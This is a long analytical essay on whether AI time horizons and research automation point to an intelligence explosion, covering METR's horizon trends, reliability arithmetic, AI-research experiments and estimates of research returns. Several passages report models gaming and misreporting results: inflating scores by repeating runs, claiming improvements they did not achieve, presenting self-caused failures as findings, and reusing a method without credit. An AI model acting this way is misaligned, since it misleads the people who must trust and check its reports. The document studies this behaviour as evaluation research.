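The forecasters originally gave the exponential and superexponential versions equal weight. Their main argument for superexponential growth is that long projects depend on general skills such as planning, noticing mistakes and changing course. Someone who can manage a two-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a four-year one, so later doublings should come more easily than earlier ones. Another argument is that an AI better than people at everything should be able to handle a task of any length, whereas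 under exponential growth the length it can handle always stays finite. The forecasters doubt that this argument works for METR's measure, which is based on how often a model succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, objected that it is unreasonable to give even 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. His objection concerned the trend before any speedup of AI research by AI, and he also doubted the argument from general skills. One of the forecasters replied that he mostly agreed about the data, which hardly distinguish the two curves, and that the team's reasons for considering a superexponential were mainly conceptual.

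The reply concedes that the singularity in this forecast's horizon is an assumption the forecasters find plausible, and that it does not come from the learning curves or capability trends. The argument from general skills has some force, but it treats a longer task as more of the same work. A task may take an expert a year because it contains one very hard problem that good project management won't solve.

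The assumption greatly affects the forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examined the same team's later model, which has 33 constants. Changing only the constant that controls how fast the doublings shorten could move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2049.

Results since *AI 2027* was published have fallen behind its superexponential curve. When METR reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, a reader of tdo's thread pointed out that the curve showed about four hours for the end of 2025. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons stayed the same as GPT-5's, that would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 22 hours. Opus 4.5, the leader at the end of the year, had a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours. Another reader noted that models scored about 75% on the programming test SWE-bench in a month when the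 scenario had them reaching 85%. The company blog Apolo reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions in February 2026 and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The original seven-month doubling trend has also predicted badly, but by being too slow. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour in February 2025, it predicts 3.3 hours a year later, when METR measured about 12. Progress has been faster than the long-run exponential but slower than *AI 2027* predicted. This fits a change to a shorter but constant doubling time at least as well as it fits continuing acceleration.

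### What an infinite horizon would mean

All these comparisons assume that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal gains in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this assumption fails for AI. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but no known unit of capability has this property. Without such a unit, a test can show that one model is better than another but not whether the latest improvement was larger than the one before, so it can't show that capability is accelerating.

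Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task in METR's data was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. In most of the range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes it hardly rose, so going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A similar flat stretch among longer tasks would make the horizon rise quickly with little gain in ability, and a steep stretch would make progress seem to stall. When they plotted their estimates of ability directly and adjusted the scale, the trend was almost identical to METR's, and they don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's plot.

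Changing the axis can do more than bend a curve. A logarithmic scale can't remove a singularity, but the time horizon can create one out of ordinary progress. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, and that its developers cut this chance by 0.2 percentage points a year:

| Year | Chance of a fatal mistake per minute | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 69 minutes |
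| 1 | 0.8% | 86 minutes |
| 2 | 0.6% | 115 minutes |
| 3 | 0.4% | 173 minutes |
| 4 | 0.2% | 346 minutes |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The horizon follows a hyperbola almost exactly and becomes infinite in year 5, even though the model improves by the same amount every year until its reliability reaches 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, meaning that the infinity comes from the scale, not from the thing being measured. Similarly, a Mercator map puts the North Pole infinitely far up the page, although an explorer can walk there.

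A perfect record is hard to reach, and if developers halved the rate of mistakes every seven months instead, the horizon would double every seven months and stay finite. But some measures need much less than perfection to become infinite. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the 50% standard with a human one. METR also recorded how often its programmers failed, so the post fits a success curve to people as well, with constants α_H and β_H, and defines the horizon as the length at which the two curves cross:

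log₂ t = (α − α_H)/(β − β_H)

The human-relative horizon becomes infinite when the model's success rate falls with task length no faster than people's does, because β − β_H is then zero. This horizon had been doubling every 1.9 months. The post also compared the curves using a standard statistical method that penalises extra constants. The method gave the hyperbola 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon, but only 45% for METR's own measure, with the other 55% going to the exponential. The author warns that these weights change considerably when a few models are left out.

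The projected date for an infinite human-relative horizon was September 2026, or as late as April 2027 if models were compared with hypothetical stronger programmers. Claude Opus 4.5 came close much earlier, since its β had nearly fallen to the human value. One version of the post was titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, or about 844,000 years, but the longest tasks in METR's set take about 30 hours. The human curve gives METR's programmers a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task and about 3% on a one-month task, so a model could have an infinite horizon in this sense while failing nearly all very long tasks, as long as it failed slightly less often than the programmers. METR thinks the programmers had too little incentive to finish the long tasks.

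The ECI has a milder form of the same weakness. Its formula gives a 100% chance of a correct answer only when ability is infinite, so a model that answered every question correctly would have no finite score until someone added harder questions. A forecaster who finds a singularity in any of these measures can test it by plotting the failure rate instead. If that rate is falling towards zero at a steady pace, the infinity comes from the choice of axis.

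## Whether longer tasks amount to autonomous research

Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research often start from the time horizon. One of them, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, calls its growth extremely striking in *Automating AI Research* (2026) and argues that AI can already automate a major part of the work. Research projects take months, and a horizon that keeps doubling will eventually cover them, but a model that can complete month-long tasks may still need people to do research.

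### Reliability over many steps

Simple arithmetic supports the forecasters. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of finishing t steps is p^t, so the number of steps it can finish with probability s is:

H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
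| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change its score on a test of single steps, but it would let the model complete tasks ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship between accuracy and task length to argue that slowing gains on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks. For task length to double five times, from one step to 32, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. Each doubling needs a smaller gain than the one before, so task length can grow exponentially while gains in single-step accuracy shrink.

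The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant and that the model never recovers from one. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolates execution errors.

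All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. One cause was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The more wrong totals Sinha and colleagues inserted into the record of previous turns, the lower the models' accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better than smaller ones did, but they were no better when the records were full of errors.

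Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. In another test, which required many additions in a single answer, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, close to the last row of the table. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because they supplied the plan, which an agent normally has to make itself.

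The assumption that models never recover from mistakes makes the formula's estimates too low for programming, where an agent can run its code, see it fail and try again. If a model with 99% accuracy per step notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand stays wrong. The length of task it can finish half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693.

But failures on real tasks don't look like random slips. If they came from independent errors at a constant rate, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the model failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks lasting roughly two hours. It probably lacked something those tasks needed, and more careful execution would not have made up for it.

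The same problem could affect a research project. Suppose a project has 693 routine steps, and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. It also has two decisions, such as which hypothesis to pursue and when to abandon it, and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. The model's chance of success is 8%, and making every routine step perfect would raise it only to 16%.

### What time-horizon tasks leave out

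In a January 2026 note, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors listed the ways its tasks differ from ordinary work (METR, 2026). According to the note, most benchmark tasks state their goal clearly and need no knowledge of an existing project. None of METR's tasks involves interacting with a person, although most work that lasts months requires collaboration. The author therefore sees no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. A model with that horizon might replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job alone.

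The journalist Timothy B. Lee adds that people often don't know at the start what needs doing. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), he points out that goals change during a project and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. No program can score that kind of work. METR also chooses what to work on before the model starts, so the tasks don't test that choice.

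Even on well-defined work, the horizon varies greatly between kinds of task. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. If errors are independent, a model that completes 12-hour tasks 50% of the time would reach 98% only on tasks of about 21 minutes. According to the note, doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because a model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

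### Messier tasks and human judges

METR's original study also compared messier and tidier tasks, and the horizon doubled at a similar rate on both, according to the reader's notes in chrisg777's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. This is moderately good evidence that progress isn't limited to artificial puzzles, but even the messier tasks had answers that could be scored.

AI models score lower when people judge their work than when automatic tests do. METR (2026) studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software-repair test. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects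 had accepted in the past. After METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the models' success rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke something else or didn't fix the problem. The models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as human programmers normally can, so METR does not conclude that they are incapable of better work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Success by the maintainers' standard seemed to rise more slowly than benchmark scores, but METR considers the evidence for this weak.

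Larger changes did worse in METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), where reviewers found none of 15 AI-written changes ready to use. Those that passed the tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of human work. The human solutions in that study averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later one. The two studies used different reviewers and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

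Epoch AI tried more recent models on its staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

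An average of 65% doesn't mean that a model can take over 65% of the work, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. However, Hong and colleagues removed one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch AI has partly automated that task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models with the highest ECI scores, and neither met the employee standard.

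### An attempt to invent a training method

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can make a discovery in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a model only one score for each attempt. The published method also uses written feedback, such as an error message, to work out which parts of the attempt to change.

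GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen that paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it did.

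Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, which benefited from random variation. If scores vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning showed that they understood this, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A laboratory using these models would have had to check everything they reported, which would reduce the time saved.

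Newer models that had probably seen the paper in their training data did better but still fell short of the published result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

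The test sets a demanding standard because a published method is one that worked, and many human ideas fail before publication. The experiment also covers only one method and doesn't show how often a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours would have matched it. It is good evidence that these models could not reliably do this kind of research in 2026, but weak evidence about how far they were from doing it. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have scored much lower.

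### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions without a score to improve. They call their method a shadow evaluation:

1. Researchers who have written a good paper but not yet published it supply its central question, without hinting at a promising approach.
2. An agent tries to answer the question and write a paper worthy of a leading conference.
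3. The original researchers review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions for six days each, with $3,000 of model use, additional GPUs, its own computer and open web access. One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tabular data was built to handle. An agent can't look up the answers, and the reviewers have spent months on the same questions.

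The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though people had to fix one software fault for them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers found a few minor results interesting and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

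The agents failed mainly in deciding what to do with those ideas. One planned to spend 42 hours comparing approaches to the personas question but settled on the first one after five hours. The other rejected its hypotheses one by one after small experiments, then concluded that no method of that kind would work. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these systems found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later identified. One AI reviewer warned that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove that nothing would work. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running a better experiment.

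More time or money might not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, with different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures. Unlike Epoch AI, they found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents abandoned attractive claims when their experiments did not support them. The models Epoch AI tested had a number to beat, which may have given them more reason to exaggerate.

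The study's main weakness is that it covers only two questions, and two failures can't establish how often agents would fail on others. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own way to answer the questions, which may have made them harsher. But the scores were so low that bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and other records for outsiders to check.

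### Mathematics and other work with checkable answers

The best evidence for autonomy comes from mathematics, where AI systems have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of combined work if all of them worked throughout.

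It is disputed how much of the idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the method came from people, the agents still completed a very long task, but people made one of its most important decisions.

In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, with little room for anyone to guide it.

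Some of the problems were important. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of recent human results. These achievements are very hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only repeat existing ideas or loses track of long arguments. Some came from newer models than those Kirgis and colleagues tested, so part of the contrast with their study may already be out of date.

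Checking is much easier in mathematics than in most research. A program can reliably check a proof written in a formal language, so a laboratory can run thousands of attempts and keep the few that work. If 9% of a laboratory's experimental findings were right and nobody could tell which, the collection would be nearly useless.

But computer checking can't be the whole explanation. The Xena Project's November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* found proof code with only about 45% of OpenAI's papers. People have to check the others by reading them, and OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error. Still, even an ordinary written proof contains the argument a reader needs to check, while an experimental paper can describe its work honestly and still be wrong because the experiment was badly chosen or the result was luck.

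AI research has some tasks with similarly clear feedback. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 18 models on a contest to improve the training of a small language model. The models completed 153 runs without human help, and the longest lasted eight days. Kirgis and colleagues list a Prime Intellect experiment in which agents beat the human baseline on the same contest. Prime Intellect isn't strongly confident that methods discovered this way would work for training large models.

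Having a measurable target was not enough for the models to succeed in Epoch AI's training-method experiment. They could calculate their scores, but each trial they ran used part of a limited GPU budget, and its result varied by chance. Models need feedback that is automatic, uses little compute and is hard to game, and much of the research on large models doesn't provide it.

Laboratories might still make rapid progress if most of their work is improving things they can measure. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is a useful step in building an AI system, and it may not require the judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked.

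### Finishing tasks, choosing problems and running the loop

An AI system that can finish long tasks may not be able to choose good research problems, and a system that can do both might still be unable to run the whole improvement loop.

Current models can finish some very long tasks, particularly when they can check their work along the way. They have chosen their own problems much less often. OpenAI's model worked through problems that mathematicians already considered interesting, and people gave the agents their questions in both AI research experiments. A system can do valuable work in a field like mathematics without proposing new questions, because the field already has a long list of worthwhile ones, but a research programme without such a list has to decide for itself what its next model needs.

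The AI Scientist, a system that chooses its own ideas, wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, Clune (2026) reports in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. This is weak evidence that the system chooses good problems, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and, according to Kirgis and colleagues, only one of the system's three papers got through. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, report a similar record for a different system. Three of its four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper for a venue that required an AI as first author.

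Automatic judges can't yet make the choice reliably either. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) found that small changes to the evaluation setup could produce very different verdicts. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers in the agents' own review process correctly rejected every draft they judged, but none of the drafts was good, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have accepted a good one.

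An AI system running the whole loop would have to decide what its successor needs, divide computing power between experiments, train the successor, confirm that it is better and let it repeat the process. None of the direct tests comes close to this. *RSI Arena* had models train assistants, but those assistants did not train others. Anthropic said in June 2026, according to The Decoder, that no system had yet designed its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

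Anthropic also says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That would be a high degree of autonomy, but a small share of decisions can greatly affect the result. The agents in the shadow evaluations made hundreds of sound engineering decisions, but their papers failed because of a few bad decisions about what to investigate and when to stop.

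## Estimates of whether research returns outpace rising difficulty

In models based on Jones's equation, even fully automated research accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so every estimate of r comes from a period when people did most of the research.

### Output growth divided by input growth

Analysts estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose better software cuts the computation needed for a given result to a quarter every year, while research effort doubles every year. Efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort, so r is 2. If effort quadrupled every year instead, r would be 1, and if it grew eightfold, r would be two-thirds.

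The division works only if efficiency has grown at a steady rate. In Jones's equation, steady growth means that extra effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so a forecaster can infer how fast difficulty has risen from how fast effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect efficiency growth to stay steady once AI begins to speed up its own development, which is when a forecaster would most want to know r.

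The next table shows what different values would mean if AI did all the research, twice the labour did twice the work, and the first doubling of efficiency took a month.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Formula reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% longer | never |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | never |
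| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% shorter | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 29% shorter | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. At an r of 0.7, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last, but the first five take about ten months in total and make the software 32 times as efficient.

### Eth and Davidson's range

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* collects estimates of r from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI. For image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, when effort was measured by the number of researchers in the field. Central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard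 method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of practice that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson argue that r could be up to twice as high if it included gains that multiply training efficiency, such as better post-training, and perhaps twice as high again if it included abilities that earlier systems lacked. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have a fixed amount. The adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and each is large enough to move an estimate across the threshold.

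The number of researchers is the weakest part of the data. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4. Few of those programmers and graduates can have worked on these algorithms, and Eth and Davidson call their assumptions questionable.

Narrower counts of researchers have the opposite problem of leaving out relevant work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. Language models use them, but the idea came largely from computer vision research, which a count of language researchers would leave out. Counting only one company's staff leaves out all work done elsewhere.

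Ho and Whitfill also estimate r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022, when software efficiency was roughly tripling every year. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, gives a growth rate for research and engineering staff across the whole sector in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Together, these figures show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Measure of research effort | Growth a year | r if software efficiency triples |
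|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.2 times | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3 times | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 3.2 times | 0.96 |

The first row gives someone working on an unrelated product the same weight as a researcher at a leading laboratory. The second leaves out computing power, while the third gives it two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. None of the rows includes the work that AI systems now do, so they probably understate how fast research effort has grown recently.

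### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's own model, published in October 2026, divides AI research into tasks and tracks two quantities:

- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is the output per unit of computation on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency too.

Computation here includes only what is used to run trained models. Multiplying it by efficiency gives effective compute, the amount of research labour that the available computers can supply, measured in human researchers.

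Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion, because a growing supply of artificial researchers would end up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can speed up by at most:

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

In this formula, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the maximum speed-up is tenfold when σ is 0 and about 370-fold when σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

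As AI takes over more research tasks, the limit on progress rises, but a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Greater capability alone therefore isn't enough for runaway self-improvement either. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among artificial researchers, because without those gains their number stays the same.

The model therefore has two versions of r. When total research effort doubles, efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. Growth keeps accelerating if and only if both are above 1.

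Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5 times a year, based on a weighted combination of four measurements. Half of the weight is on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science exam, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is on three measurements of training efficiency. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4 times a year, so efficiency returns are just above 1.

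The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the times people took on METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The formula is:

r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, s is the share of horizon growth that comes from software rather than extra training compute, and g_h and g_R are the growth rates of the horizon and of research staff. With his main estimates, the expression equals 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.5.

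Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from a plausible range.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurred in the 49% of simulations where both were above 1. In another 37%, only efficiency was 1 or lower. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy to support a precise figure.

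He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency progress matters most. Knowing its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. When the simulations are ranked by their rate of efficiency progress, none in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

That ranking partly reflects the ranges he chose. The range for efficiency progress is almost fivefold, but the range for growth in research effort is less than twofold and excludes the slow growth across the whole sector. With a wider range, research effort would account for more of the uncertainty.

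The capability estimate of 3.45 is also uncertain, because Tadepalli fitted k to only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting k to all tasks longer than an hour would lower capability returns to about 1.4, and also setting σ to 0 would lower them to about 0.5. The time horizon may also be the wrong measure, because a model can handle longer tasks without getting better at choosing what to investigate, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations failed.

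Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion with a different method. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1, and ask how much each gain in capability adds to research. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. Based on what Anthropic's engineers say about their own productivity, they estimate that the recent increase was about 9% per point, and they expect it to rise.

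Tadepalli acknowledges that his model never reaches full automation and that it treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, and in a software intelligence explosion the computers available for this would stay the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether additional research labour could compensate. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies increase computing power per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. The answer changes what r has to be:

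- If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace experiments well enough for the usual condition, r above 1, to apply.
- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending must be above 1. With a share of one-third, r must be above 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall short.
- If it is below 1, no amount of AI labour can sustain an explosion by itself. Progress would have to make further progress so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

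Their data contain 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also estimated a second version, in which useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest models. Under that assumption, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, because models grew faster than computing prices fell. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

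The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but the second version also holds training compute constant. The fixed ratio then makes research compute constant too, so the estimate reflects only changes in headcount.

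The more optimistic result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold, though they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

Software progress could still speed up greatly despite a compute bottleneck, but the limit depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. If labour and computing power start with equal weight in the same formula, an elasticity of 0.5 allows at most a twofold speed-up.

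Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to find ways around the shortage, partly because experiments need less compute when software is more efficient. But developers also use efficient software to build more powerful models, and if experiments have to grow along with those models, researchers can't run more of them. The disagreement therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which supports Eth and Davidson, though the history of software progress is less encouraging for their view.

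### Why measurements of software progress disagree

Estimates usually start from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Such studies estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better software. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The total gain was about 22,000-fold.

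Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which inventions had made training more efficient. They removed individual improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain because some of them overlapped.

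Experiments at different scales accounted for much of the missing progress. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the switch to transformers made training 352 times as compute-efficient. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data improved efficiency by a further factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale.

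On this reconstruction, all the improvements together raised software efficiency about 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets, but only about 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations. This weakens the idea of effective compute, because software progress and hardware growth are not separate sources of improvement if software efficiency depends on the amount of compute.

It also means measured software progress can continue without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM of the same performance grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so software progress measured against the transformer is zero.

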